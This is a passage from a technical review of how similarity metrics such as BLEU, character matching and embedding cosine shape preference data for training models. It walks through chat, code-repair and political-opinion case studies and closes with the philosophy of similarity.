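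| Model and training | Average length in tokens | Answers with Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitation | 947 | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BLEU | 686 | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | 554 | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 675 | 42.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BLEU | 578 | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | 764 | 90.9% |

The reward model led to more Markdown than BLEU did, and BLEU led to more than imitation did, on these models and on the smaller Qwen. BLEU led to longer answers than the reward model did on both Qwen models, but shorter ones on Llama.

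Some phrasing changed without any obvious incentive. After training with BLEU, the larger Qwen model opened 27.1% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the smaller one 51.6%. After training with the reward model, they often opened with "Sure!" instead. "Certainly!" appears in fewer than 1% of the references, so word overlap can hardly have rewarded it. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a latent habit of the Qwen models. The Llama models rarely used either opening. The researchers removed these openings before the human evaluation, so the annotators' ratings do not reflect them.

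Accuracy did not depend only on whether a metric takes meaning into account. Chang and colleagues measured it with a program that extracts factual claims from an answer and checks them against web searches. On two sets of questions, the larger Qwen model did better after training with BLEU than with the reward model or imitation. On a third, it did about as well with BLEU as with the reward model. When Zhao and colleagues used BERTScore labels to train text reconstruction, factual recovery did not improve. The tasks are too different to rank the two metrics, but a plausible explanation for the BLEU result is that a model that learns to reuse the wording of a well-informed reference will often reuse its names, dates and figures too.

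## Code repair: resemblance to an accepted fix

When a model repairs a program, developers can run tests to check whether the program now works, however little the repair resembles the one a human wrote. The tests therefore provide a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the similarity metric. Translations and chat answers seldom come with such a measure.

References are plentiful too. On sites such as GitHub, a user reports a fault, a developer submits a patch (a set of changes to the code), and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. Each merged patch can serve as the reference for the fault it was meant to fix.

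*SWE-Master* (2026) describes the usual reward based on tests. Some tests reproduce the fault and must change from failing to passing, while others passed before the repair and must still pass. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so a repair that fails one test out of fifty gets the same reward as one that changes nothing.

Running tests also takes a lot of computation. According to *Agentic Interpretation* (2026), a single verdict can require fetching the code, building it and running it in an isolated container, and a training run may judge around 100,000 patches. Many projects lack good tests, and *SWE-RM* (2025) notes that this limits the code developers can use for this kind of training.

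### Rewarding a patch for its text

SWE-RL, a method that researchers at Meta published in 2025, avoids running tests during training. A language model reads the fault report and the files concerned, reasons about them and writes an edit. A program then compares the resulting patch with the merged one:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output is malformed,}\\[2pt] \dfrac{2M}{T} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

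$T$ is the total number of characters in the two patches, and $M$ is the number that match. To find the matches, the program uses a standard Python tool that looks for the longest stretch of text both patches share, then repeats the search on the text to either side. Identical patches score 1. An output is malformed if, for example, the program cannot apply its edit to the files.

Suppose a shop's software lets the stock count `x` fall below zero, and the accepted fix adds one line that resets negative counts to zero. The table shows scores for two other candidates for that line.

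| Added line | Effect | Score |
|---|---|---|
| `if x < 0: x = 0` | Correct (the accepted fix) | 1.00 |
| `if x > 0: x = 0` | Wipes out all positive stock counts | 0.93 |
| `x = max(x, 0)` | Correct | 0.36 |

The second line has one wrong character out of 15. The third does exactly what the accepted fix does, but shares only five characters with it in matching order. A preference pair built from these two candidates by similarity would label the harmful line as better, while labeling by a test would reverse the preference. A single wrong character matters even less to the score in longer patches, lowering it by only 0.002 in a patch of 500 characters.

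Like the BLEU experiments on chat models, SWE-RL trains with GRPO, which reinforces patches that score above the average for the same fault and discourages those that score below it. If the average for this fault were 0.6, training would push the model away from `max`. The Meta researchers acknowledge that their reward may keep the model from exploring equivalent solutions.

### Graded similarity against exact matches

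They also trained a version whose reward was 1 for an exact copy of the merged patch and 0 for any other well-formed patch. The table compares the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs. The model received the files that needed changing and had one attempt to fix each bug.

| Training | Well-formed edits | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters) | 12.2% | 5.4% |
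| Imitating worked examples | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| SWE-RL, exact match | 94.2% | 29.0% |
| SWE-RL, graded similarity | 95.6% | 34.8% |

The model trained with the graded reward scored 5.8 points higher on repair than the one trained with the exact-match reward, which fits the researchers' explanation that the graded reward gives credit for partly correct patches. Real patches vary so much that the average exact-match reward was still about zero at the end of training.

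But that version's repair rate still rose from 5.4% to 29.0%, with almost no reward for resembling the reference. The most likely reason is the penalty for malformed output. Before training, the model wrote a usable edit for only 12.2% of the faults. It repaired 44% of the faults for which it wrote a usable edit, compared with 36% after training with graded similarity. The usable edits before training were probably for easier faults, so the model probably didn't get worse at repair. Still, much of SWE-RL's gain seems to have come from learning to write edits that a program could apply.

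The results were similar in mathematics, which the training did not cover. The model's score rose from 63.2% to 73.7% when answers had to follow a prescribed format, but only from 70.9% to 73.7% when they didn't.

SWE-RL's training used no tests, but the fuller procedure behind its score of 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified did. For each fault, that procedure generated 500 patches and chose one with the help of up to 30 tests that the model had written itself. The score was the best at the time for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters, though current models score far higher.

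Together AI reported a comparable figure for DeepSWE, a repair agent rewarded only when its final answer passed all the tests. Its score rose from 23% to 42% in 200 training steps. DeepSWE started from a different model and took many steps to repair each fault, so comparing the two results doesn't show which reward is better.

### Five rewards on the same models

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, made a more direct comparison, though for writing short programs from a description instead of repairing existing ones. They trained four models with seven or eight billion parameters on 1,438 hard problems, using one of five rewards at a time:

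- format: whether a program can extract any code from the answer;
- syntax: whether the code is grammatical Python;
- static checking: the score from Pylint, a tool that looks for undefined names, unused variables, poor style and similar faults without running the code;
- similarity to a reference solution;
- execution: the share of tests that the code passes.

Their similarity score is less literal than SWE-RL's:

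$$s = 0.3\cos(u,u^*) + 0.7\cos(v,v^*).$$

The stars mark the reference solution. The vector $u$ records the words and symbols in the code and short sequences of them. The vector $v$ records the number of grammatical elements such as loops and comparisons, which elements contain which, and the depth of nesting. A program with different variable names can therefore still get a high score. So can one that returns `b - a` where the reference returns `a - b`, because it has the same elements in the same numbers and so gets the full 0.7 for structure.

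The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged across the study's five benchmark scores. Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder generate code from left to right. DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many passes.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.1 | 70.7 | 53.9 | 58.8 |
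| Format | 70.4 | 70.5 | 52.3 | 56.6 |
| Syntax | 71.4 | 70.5 | 45.0 | 58.6 |
| Similarity | 69.9 | 71.1 | 53.2 | 57.3 |
| Static checking | 70.0 | 71.2 | 55.5 | 61.4 |
| Execution | 72.6 | 71.1 | 52.2 | 59.4 |

Training on preference data built by similarity left three of the four models slightly worse than before. Data built by execution gave better results than similarity on Qwen2.5-Coder and Dream-Coder, equal results on Seed-Coder and worse results on DiffuCoder. Static checking, which needs neither tests nor a reference, gave the best average on three of the models.

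Most of these gaps are small, and each figure comes from a single training run. One problem on the HumanEval benchmark is worth 0.6 percentage points. The averages also hide larger changes on individual benchmarks. Similarity raised DiffuCoder's HumanEval score from 65.2% to 68.9% but cut its score on LiveCodeBench, which uses newer problems, from 13.4% to 7.1%.

The difficulty of the training problems made a clearer difference for Qwen2.5-Coder. After training on easy problems, it averaged 71.8% with similarity and 71.9% with execution. On medium problems the figures were 71.8% and 72.3%, and on hard ones 69.9% and 72.6%. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that on hard problems, code that looks like the solution is more likely to be wrong. DiffuCoder did not follow this pattern.

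They also trained two of the models on sums of rewards. Adding similarity to the other four rewards raised Qwen2.5-Coder's average from 71.1% to 72.1% and DiffuCoder's from 50.0% to 50.7%, but both models did better with execution alone than with all five. For DiffuCoder, every sum of rewards gave a lower average than no training. Similarity was always the last reward added, so its effect in smaller combinations is unknown.

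Similarity did save training time for the two models that write from left to right. Training them with execution took about twice as long as with the simplest rewards, while training with similarity was among the fastest. Part of the saving came from shorter answers, which the models learned to write because the reference solutions were concise. For the diffusion models, the choice of reward hardly affected training time.

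These results look worse for similarity than SWE-RL's, but Ouyang and colleagues started with models that already specialised in code, which had less to gain from learning a format. A repair also leaves most of a program unchanged, so there may be fewer good ways to write a repair than a whole program. That would make a single reference a better guide for repairs, but neither study tested this.

### Making bugs realistic

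Tests cannot judge everything about code, even in principle. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) wanted more bugs to train on, so they had one model alternate between a generator, which damaged a correct program, and a fixer, which tried four times to repair it. The fixer earned reward for passing the tests. The generator earned reward for bugs that broke at least one test and that the fixer repaired in some but not all of its four attempts.

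The tests accepted any edit that broke the program, however odd. The generator drifted towards bugs that were hard to fix but unlike real ones. The fixer's success on realistic bugs rose early in training and then fell, with the largest drop on bugs that people had written or edited.

Choi and colleagues countered the drift with 900 reference bugs. They used an encoder to embed the difference between the correct program and the generated bug, and measured its average cosine similarity $s(b)$ to the five nearest reference bugs, which they had embedded in the same way. The generator's reward became

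$$r = r_{\text{base}} + 0.2\,\text{clip}\big(s(b) - B\big),$$

where $r_{\text{base}}$ is the reward for a valid bug of suitable difficulty, $B$ is a running average of the generator's recent similarity scores, and clip limits the size of the adjustment. Similarity is a small bonus here, and a high score can't turn a working program into a valid bug. They also gave the fixer some of the reference bugs to repair directly.

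The fixer's test set had 127 programming tasks, each with bugs from four sources. Ordinary self-play repaired 29.1% of the bugs. Adding the similarity reward raised this to 30.9%, adding reference bugs to the fixer's training raised it to 29.5%, and doing both raised it to 36.1%. The similarity reward alone repaired only about nine more bugs out of 508, so the evidence for it comes mainly from combining it with reference bugs. In another comparison in the paper, ordinary self-play reached 20.9% and the full method 35.5%, which suggests that the result for ordinary self-play varies a good deal between runs.

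The choice of reference bugs affected what the fixer learned. The table shows the percentage of bugs repaired, by source.

| Reference bugs | All | Human | Model, edited by a human | Qwen2.5-Coder | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary self-play) | 29.1 | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 |
| Human only | 34.4 | 67.5 | 37.8 | 11.8 | 11.0 |
| Language models only | 32.0 | 65.4 | 41.7 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
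| All four sources | 36.1 | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 |

The encoder mattered much less. Replacing it with CodeBERT, an older one, changed the overall rate from 36.1% to 36.4%. But in the robot experiments, changing the encoder could undo most of the benefit of training. One reason may be that tests still decided what counted as a bug and as a repair, so a poor similarity score could do little damage.

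Resemblance is a sensible target when generating bugs because the aim is to produce typical ones. A repair is meant to produce a working program, and resemblance to an accepted fix is only indirect evidence that it does. Even for bugs, "realistic" means close to the 900 examples, so the bonus steers the generator away from real kinds of mistakes that the collection lacks.

### What passing the tests leaves out

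Even when tests exist, they may not be enough to decide which repair is better, because they check only what someone thought to test. Ouyang and colleagues note that pass rates don't measure whether code is efficient, readable or easy to maintain, and that code which passes may still have security holes. *SWE-Gate* (2026) builds repair tasks in which a natural-looking repair passes the functional tests but breaks a further constraint, which a second set of tests checks.

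Maintainers have usually reviewed a merged patch for naming, layout and safety checks, so a patch that resembles it may share these features. This is the best argument for keeping some similarity in the reward even where tests exist. But a similarity score weights each feature by how much text it takes up. If the accepted patch has 400 characters, 30 of which check a user's permission, a copy without the check still scores 0.96, and a safe patch with different variable names could easily score lower.

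The accepted patch can also inform a judgment without being the target. In *SWE-World* (2026), a language model predicts the outcome of the tests instead of running them. The model is instructed to consider how the new patch differs from the accepted one, but the reward depends on whether it predicts that every test will pass. `x = max(x, 0)` can therefore receive the full reward if the model correctly identifies it as equivalent to the accepted patch.

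## Political opinions: shared wording and shared stance

Votes can show whether a person agrees with a political statement, just as tests can show whether a repaired program works. On the online platforms Polis and Remesh, participants write short statements about an issue and vote on statements by others. Nobody votes on every statement, so organisers have to estimate each participant's views on the rest. One way is to embed the participant's own words and assume that the participant would endorse statements with nearby embeddings.

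Researchers already use embeddings in this way. De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, check whether the few questions that reach an expert panel represent everyone in a deliberation, and they use cosine similarity between questions to measure how well a question serves a participant. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) simulates lawmakers with language models and turns their written replies into agreement ratings by comparing each reply with five fixed sentences. (Polis draws its own map of opinion from votes, not from text.)

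In *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tested whether this kind of closeness measures agreement. They distinguish semantic similarity, which is high when two texts cover the same subject in similar terms, from preferential similarity, which is high when the writer of one text would endorse the other.

In the paper's opening example, a participant wrote that something should be legal and added, "Religion has no place in politics if we truly want to be free." One candidate statement changes only "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place." Another calls for secular laws in different words, though it never says that the thing in question should be legal. Using the encoder sentence-T5-XL, the first candidate's cosine similarity to the participant's text was 0.87 and the second's was 0.82. Preference data built from these distances, with the participant's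 text as the reference, would therefore label the opposite opinion as better.

### Splitting the cosine margin

Blair and colleagues explain the error by splitting each embedding in two. They assume that, for a given topic, stance occupies a small set of directions in the embedding space, and that everything else, such as vocabulary and style, lies at right angles to them. An embedding $a$ is then the sum of a stance part $a_S$ and a remainder $a_\perp$. The encoder scales all embeddings to length one, so the cosine of two texts is simply their dot product. Multiplying out the product gives four terms, but the two that mix stance with the remainder are zero because the directions are at right angles. For a participant's text $a$, a statement $p$ that the participant prefers and a statement $n$ that the participant likes less, the difference between the two cosines is

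$$\cos(a,p)-\cos(a,n) = \underbrace{a_S\cdot(p_S-n_S)}_{\Delta_S} \;+\; \underbrace{a_\perp\cdot(p_\perp-n_\perp)}_{\Delta_T}.$$

This difference is the cosine margin, and the metric orders the triplet correctly when the margin is positive. $\Delta_S$ is the contribution of stance, and $\Delta_T$ is the contribution of wording and everything else.

Made-up numbers can reproduce the scores in the example. Suppose stance is a single direction, and the participant's text and the secular-laws statement both have a value of 0.2 on it, while the reversed statement has −0.2. Stance then contributes 0.04 to the first statement's cosine and −0.04 to the second's. If wording contributes 0.78 and 0.91, the totals are 0.82 and 0.87. The stance difference $\Delta_S$ is 0.08 and the wording difference $\Delta_T$ is −0.13, so the margin is −0.05. The encoder represents the difference in stance, but the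 shared wording has a larger effect on the margin.

In the model of agreement that Blair and colleagues use, only the stance part matters. A participant's agreement with a statement $x$ is $-\lVert a_S-x_S\rVert^2$, so it falls with the squared distance between their stances. The difference in agreement between $p$ and $n$ works out as

$$2\Delta_S + \lVert n_S\rVert^2 - \lVert p_S\rVert^2 .$$

Compared with this, cosine adds the wording term and leaves out the last two terms. Leaving them out can matter for moderates. If a participant sits at 0.2 on the stance direction, the dot product of their stance with a statement at 0.6 is 0.12, while with a statement at 0.2 it is 0.04. A metric built on that product would rank the more extreme statement as closer, whereas squared distance would rank the moderate one as closer.

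### Why ordinary votes hide the problem

People on the same side of an issue often use the same words. Supporters of a higher minimum wage may write about a living wage and opponents about lost jobs. In such cases, $\Delta_S$ and $\Delta_T$ usually have the same sign, and a metric that responds only to vocabulary will predict many votes.

Blair and colleagues sorted the statements that people had voted on into five equal groups by cosine similarity to the voter's own text. With each of four encoders, approval rose steadily from the most distant group to the closest, by 15 to 20 percentage points in total. Cosine similarity therefore predicts agreement to some extent, but this result doesn't show whether it does so through shared stance or shared wording.

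The data came from 11 datasets with 1,462 participants, 3,958 statements and about 1.46 million triplets. Three were surveys, two on abortion and one on personalised chatbots, in which people wrote about their views and then rated AI-generated statements. Three were Remesh discussions of campus protests, foreign intervention and the right to assemble. The other five were Polis conversations on subjects such as Brexit and universal basic income.

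The evidence is less evenly spread than these totals suggest. One Polis conversation, from Bowling Green, supplies 93% of the triplets. Blair and colleagues average over datasets so that it doesn't dominate the results, but this gives a lot of weight to the small datasets, four of which (out of 11 overall) had only 19 test participants in total.

### Triplets that set wording against stance

To separate the two explanations, the study used GPT-4o to rewrite participants' real statements in two ways, once with nearly the same words but the opposite stance, and once with the same stance in new words. This gave 875 constructed triplets. The table shows the percentage that cosine similarity ordered correctly before and after the retraining described below, compared with 50% for guessing.

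| Encoder | Votes, before | Votes, after | Constructed, before | Constructed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 68.6 | 48.3 | 80.0 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 63.0 | 26.7 | 78.7 |
| BGE-large | 59.2 | 61.1 | 6.3 | 32.8 |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8 | 58.6 | 8.2 | 27.4 |

BGE-large predicted real votes better than chance, but it put the opposite opinion closer in about 820 of the 875 constructed triplets. Newer or more specialised encoders did not predict votes better than sentence-T5-XL. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which the study of simulated lawmakers uses, ordered 62.9% of the vote triplets correctly, and an encoder trained to recognise stance ordered 58.5% correctly.

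The test does not establish Blair and colleagues' conclusion that cosine's success on ordinary votes comes almost entirely from wording and other features that happen to go with agreement. In a separate sample of such rewrites, word overlap with the original averaged 70% for the opposite-stance versions and 12% for the same-stance versions (words in both texts as a share of all the words in either). With a gap that wide, wording can outweigh a real response to stance, as in the made-up numbers above. The same response could still decide which of two statements ranks higher when both overlap about equally with the participant's text.

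Opposing arguments seldom look so alike in practice. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, found an average overlap of 9% between ordinary arguments in their data, compared with 59% for pairs in which a language model had reversed the stance. But even with ordinary arguments, when they instructed one of the strongest current encoders to find arguments on a given side of a claim, 39.7% of its results were about the right claim but took the wrong side.

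### Reducing the weight of wording

Suppose a metric multiplies the wording part by a weight $\lambda$, where $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary cosine. With the made-up numbers, the margin becomes $0.08 - 0.13\lambda$, so the label is correct when $\lambda$ is below about 0.62.

Blair and colleagues prove a general result about this weight. They measure the error of a metric by the loss that follows from the Bradley–Terry model,

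$$R(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+e^{-\Delta_S-\lambda\Delta_T})\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over triplets. The theorem requires that, for any given stance parts, $\Delta_T$ is on average zero or negative, and that it is negative on average in at least some cases. In other words, wording never helps the preferred statement on average and sometimes hurts it. Then $R(\lambda) < R(1)$ for every $\lambda$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1, so any such reduction in the weight of wording lowers the loss.

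The proof looks at the slope of the loss at $\lambda = 0$, which is

$$R'(0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{-\Delta_T}{1+e^{\Delta_S}}\right].$$

The denominator is positive and depends only on stance, so if $\Delta_T$ tends to be negative, the slope is positive. The loss is also convex in $\lambda$, so its slope never decreases as $\lambda$ grows, and the loss rises all the way from $\lambda = 0$ to $\lambda = 1$. For the made-up triplet, the loss is 0.654 at $\lambda = 0$, 0.686 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.718 at $\lambda = 1$.

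The theorem applies to triplets like the constructed ones. On ordinary data, where wording tends to agree with stance, the slope at zero is negative, and giving wording a little weight predicts votes better than giving it none. A developer who tunes a metric only for accuracy on ordinary votes therefore has a reason to keep wording in it, even though the metric is not supposed to measure wording.

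Training on constructed triplets can also go too far. On these triplets, the slope of the loss is positive when the weight on shared words is zero, so a negative weight lowers the loss further, and shared words would start to reduce a statement's similarity score. Blair and colleagues stop training early to avoid this. Sparacino and colleagues saw a related overcorrection when the only wrong answers they used to train encoders were arguments on the wrong side of the same claim. On one test set, the share of results with the right stance but the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Mixing in other kinds of wrong answers reduced the problem for their strongest encoder, but two weaker ones then made more stance errors.

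### Retraining the encoder

For their training data, Blair and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 write five opinions, from strongly supportive to strongly opposed, on each of 2,000 issues. GPT-4o rewrote a sample of these into triplets of the same kind as the test triplets. They trained sentence-T5-XL on 750 triplets, using the Bradley–Terry loss on the difference between the two cosines. Training took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

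Accuracy on the constructed triplets rose from 48.3% to 80.0%, but accuracy on real votes rose only from 65.2% to 68.6%. In the legal example, the opposite opinion now scored 0.79 and the matching one 0.81, so the label flipped by only 0.02. BGE-large and all-mpnet-base also improved, but they still placed the opposite opinion closer in about seven out of ten constructed triplets.

In one control, statements with the same stance also shared words in the training triplets, as they ordinarily do. Accuracy on votes still rose to 67.0%, about half the full gain, while accuracy on constructed triplets reached only 59.3%. In a second control, training on similar triplets with more aggressive settings raised accuracy on constructed triplets to 71.1% but lowered accuracy on votes to 64.3%. An encoder can therefore improve a lot on the constructed test while getting slightly worse at predicting what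 people endorse.

The same GPT-4o prompt produced the training triplets and the test triplets, so the encoder may have learned GPT-4o's rewriting patterns along with the difference between stance and wording. Blair and colleagues checked this by generating training triplets with two other prompts and two other models. Accuracy on the constructed test stayed between 79.2% and 80.6%. They also swapped the correct and incorrect statements in 10% of the training triplets, which left accuracy on votes almost unchanged at 68.5%. Random swaps are a mild test, though, because a language model that gets a political position wrong would probably do so repeatedly. The votes are better evidence than the constructed test because people cast them independently of GPT-4o.

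The retrained encoder predicted votes better for 51.6% of the 442 test participants and worse for 31.2%, with an average gain of 2.0 percentage points per person. The paper doesn't report how the people with worse predictions differed from the rest.

### Learning a projection from votes

Where people have already voted on a topic, a developer can leave the encoder alone and learn which directions in its embeddings matter for that topic. Blair and colleagues fitted a table of numbers $L$ that reduces each embedding to a short list, and scored a statement by

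$$U(a,x) = -\lVert L^\top a - L^\top x\rVert^2 .$$

This is the earlier model of agreement, except that the stance directions are learned from votes instead of assumed. Blair and colleagues fitted a separate projection for each dataset and tested it on other participants in the same dataset. The table gives the percentage of triplets ordered correctly with sentence-T5-XL, including their results for projections of different sizes.

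| Metric | Votes | Constructed |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, original encoder | 65.2 | 48.3 |
| Cosine, retrained encoder | 68.6 | 80.0 |
| Projection to 1 number | 70.1 | 74.0 |
| Projection to 20 numbers | 77.6 | 81.1 |
| Projection to 100 numbers | 77.3 | 80.3 |
| Projection to 20 numbers, retrained encoder | 78.0 | 87.4 |

Even a single direction learned from votes predicted other people's votes better than the retrained encoder did, and 20 directions gained 12.4 points over plain cosine. In the legal example, the scores became −0.74 for the opposite opinion and 0.99 for the matching one. These gains didn't require a better encoder because the embeddings already contained information about stance, but cosine gave it too little weight.

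The projection needed about 50 labelled triplets on a topic to overtake the retrained encoder, and adding more beyond about 1,000 helped little. A more flexible, nonlinear version did worse, at 73.5% on votes. Replacing the distance with a dot product, which removes the correction for moderates described above, made no real difference on votes (77.9%) but lowered accuracy on the constructed triplets to 73.3%.

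Accuracy levels off at 20 numbers, which fits the assumption that stance occupies a small part of the embedding but doesn't show that those 20 directions contain only stance. A projection fitted to votes keeps whatever predicts votes, including wording that one side happens to favour. Blair and colleagues suspect that this is why first retraining the encoder added 6.3 points on the constructed triplets and almost nothing on votes. Dividing the embedding cleanly into stance and wording is a useful model, but nobody has observed the two parts separately.

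### Whose views would count as close

Blair and colleagues varied the encoders and scoring rules but did not train a policy on the resulting preferences. A developer might do so to build a language model that drafts statements on behalf of participants, using each participant's text as the reference. If the drafts differed in the same ways as ordinary statements do, about 35% of the labels from sentence-T5-XL and about 41% of those from BGE-large would contradict the participant's own judgment.

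Training could make this worse by steering the model toward the metric's rare failures, as it did with BLEURT and the hotel passage. A draft that repeats a participant's favourite phrases while softening or reversing the demand is unusual in a real debate, but it would score highly. However, two drafts from the same model may be so similar in style that wording seldom determines which scores higher. Only an experiment could show which effect is stronger.

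The nearest evidence comes from models that simulate particular people. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate users' real comments and found that it picked up surface habits such as emojis but missed the point of the comment. A language model judged how well the simulated comments matched the real ones in features such as stance and emotion. Imitation lowered the average score from 9.5 to 6.5, while rewarding the model for both the comment itself and correctly inferring those features raised it to 13.2. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) reports that a similarity reward made simulated comments cover more of the real comment's content. Training on similarity therefore need not produce comments that match only on the surface, but neither study built its preferences from embedding distances between political opinions.

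If wording dominated the labels, participants would be counted as closer to opponents who share their vocabulary than to allies who don't. Two people who write about freedom and religion may want opposite laws. Someone who supports the majority's position for an unusual reason, or in terms nobody else uses, could look like an outsider. A drafting model could then appear to represent a group by repeating its slogans, and an audit based on the same distances would not detect that the group's demand was missing.

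Dialect speakers may not be among those counted as far away. In *The Dialect Tax* (2026), the text encoder scored dialect versions of a sentence as very similar to the standard English original, and more similar than any of the translations into other languages. But high similarity doesn't settle how dialect affects preference labels, because those depend on which of two candidates scores higher. In the legal example, a candidate with a similarity of 0.82, which is also high, lost to one with 0.87.

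People who write little are a better-documented case. GPT-4o classified 913 of the retrained encoder's errors and attributed about a fifth to the participant's text containing too little information to predict the vote. In the Bowling Green conversation, where comments are short, the share was 73%. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reports a similar result with a method that uses no embeddings. It predicted 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion from the probability a language model assigned to each statement when given the person's opinion. The predictions improved when the model was given more of the person's writing, but they remained fairly weak.

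A better metric would also change how organisers group participants, though perhaps not by much. On Remesh, people sorted into groups by the original encoder agreed with comments from their own group 5.6 percentage points more often than with comments from other groups. The difference was 6.7 points with the retrained encoder and 6.6 with the projection. Blair and colleagues advise against treating such embeddings as a perfect record of anyone's considered judgment and against basing binding decisions on them.

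Votes on the topic are the most effective correction in the study, but using them raises the question of whose views count. A participant who approves five statements and rejects five supplies 25 triplets, so two such people could in principle provide the 50 needed to beat the retrained encoder. The projection would then measure how close everyone else's views are by the distinctions those two people made between the statements.

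## When choosing a metric is a value judgment

If two participants' votes can define closeness for everyone else in a debate, choosing the metric is a decision about other people. It is less clear how far this holds for the other cases. The table compares all seven cases. Where an entry gives two alternatives, their order is the same across the row.

| Case | Choice | What it favoured | Size of the effect | Outside standard |
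|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Position error, or weighted driving features | Matching positions, or staying on the road | Realism 0.714 or 0.739 (0.721 before) | Partial: the realism score uses similar features |
| Robot lifting a cube | Temporal optimal transport, or PGPG | Keeping the expert's pace, or finishing steps in order | Success 20.7% or 96.7% (44.0% before) | Yes: task success |
| Image restoration | PSNR, or appearance scores | Accurate pixels, or sharp detail | LPIPS distance 0.264 or 0.287 (0.269 before) | Partial: the original shows accuracy, not appeal |
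| Translation | No selection, or selection by MetricX | Accuracy, or fluency | Accuracy penalty 1.23 or 2.36 in user reviews | Yes: errors marked by experts |
| Chat | BLEU, or a reward model | The reference's wording, or more Markdown | Benchmark average 44.6 or 45.9 (34.3 before) | Weak: mostly a language model as judge |
| Code | Similarity to a solution, or passing tests | Familiar structure, or working code | 69.9% or 72.6% solved (71.1% before) | Yes: tests |
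| Political opinions | Cosine, or a projection learned from votes | Shared wording, or shared voting patterns | 65.2% or 77.6% of votes ordered correctly | Yes: votes |

Each row has its own unit, so the cases can't be ranked by the sizes shown. The translation row concerns selection at decoding, and no policy was trained in the last row. The robot row shows an unusually wide gap, but on the square nut, plain time warping did as well as PGPG.

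In every case, at least one metric gave little weight to something people cared about, such as a correct price or the difference between "legal" and "illegal". The cases differ more in whether anyone could prove that one metric's labels were worse. A cube is either off the table or not, so the researchers could tell which labels were worse. In image restoration, PSNR and the appearance scores each looked better by their own standard, and nobody could use the original photograph to decide which standard should count.

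Crude metrics sometimes did well. BLEU nearly matched a reward model in chat, chrF agreed with human ratings better than COMET did in the 2025 translation contest, and a character count helped train a model that repaired about a third of the bugs in a benchmark. Some of this success had other causes, such as the model learning to write usable edits. Crude metrics also work better when most departures from the reference are faults. When the reference is a well-informed answer, an output that shares little with it is often worse. Crude metrics fail when a small departure matters more than a large one, as when one wrong character empties a shop's stock count or one changed word reverses an opinion.

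Whether a difference matters depends on what someone wants from the output. Philosophers made this point about similarity in general long before anyone used similarity to build preference data.

### Similar in what respect?

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman called similarity "a pretender, an imposter, a quack" in his 1972 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, 2020). He argued that "A is similar to B" has no definite meaning until someone specifies in what respect. Once they do, the word "similar" is no longer needed, because saying that two apples are similar in being red just means that both are red.

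To judge how similar things are, someone has to weigh the respects in which they are compared as well as list them. In one of Goodman's examples, suitcases stand at an airport check-in desk. A bystander may notice their shape and colour, the pilot cares about their weight, and the owners care about where they are going. Which two suitcases are most alike depends on who is comparing them. In another example, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water coloured bright red with vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but a thirsty person would group the first with the third.

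Even when items differ in only one measurable quality, measuring it may not settle which are most alike. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D next to it than to the C an octave higher, but a musician may well hear the two Cs as more alike.

A similarity metric avoids the vagueness that Goodman describes because it already fixes the respects in which texts are compared and their weights. Cosine similarity with a fixed encoder, for example, gives a definite number for every pair of texts. But Goodman's argument does rule out the common defence that such a metric simply measures how similar two outputs are, because there is no such quantity until somebody has decided which respects count.

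### The ugly duckling theorem

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that counting all respects equally, to avoid choosing among them, makes every pair of different things equally similar. His result is called the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that a duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

An example with three birds shows why. One white swan is on the bank of a pond, another is on the water, and a grey duckling is on the bank. Two descriptions count here as the same property if they apply to the same birds, so there are seven properties that at least one bird has.

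| Property | Swan on the bank | Swan on the water | Duckling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a bird | yes | yes | yes |
| Is white | yes | yes | no |
| Is on the bank | yes | no | yes |
| Is grey or on the water | no | yes | yes |
| Is white and on the bank | yes | no | no |
| Is on the water | no | yes | no |
| Is grey | no | no | yes |

The two swans share two properties, being birds and being white. The duckling also shares two properties with the swan on the bank and two with the swan on the water.

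The general proof is as short. Take any two of $n$ things. To specify a property that both have, one only needs to say, for each of the other $n-2$ things, whether it has the property too. That gives two options for each, and so

$$\underbrace{2\times 2\times\dots\times 2}_{n-2} = 2^{\,n-2}$$

shared properties, whichever two things one picked. The number of properties that the first has and the second lacks is also $2^{n-2}$, by the same reasoning. Any similarity score that depends only on these counts is therefore the same for every pair.

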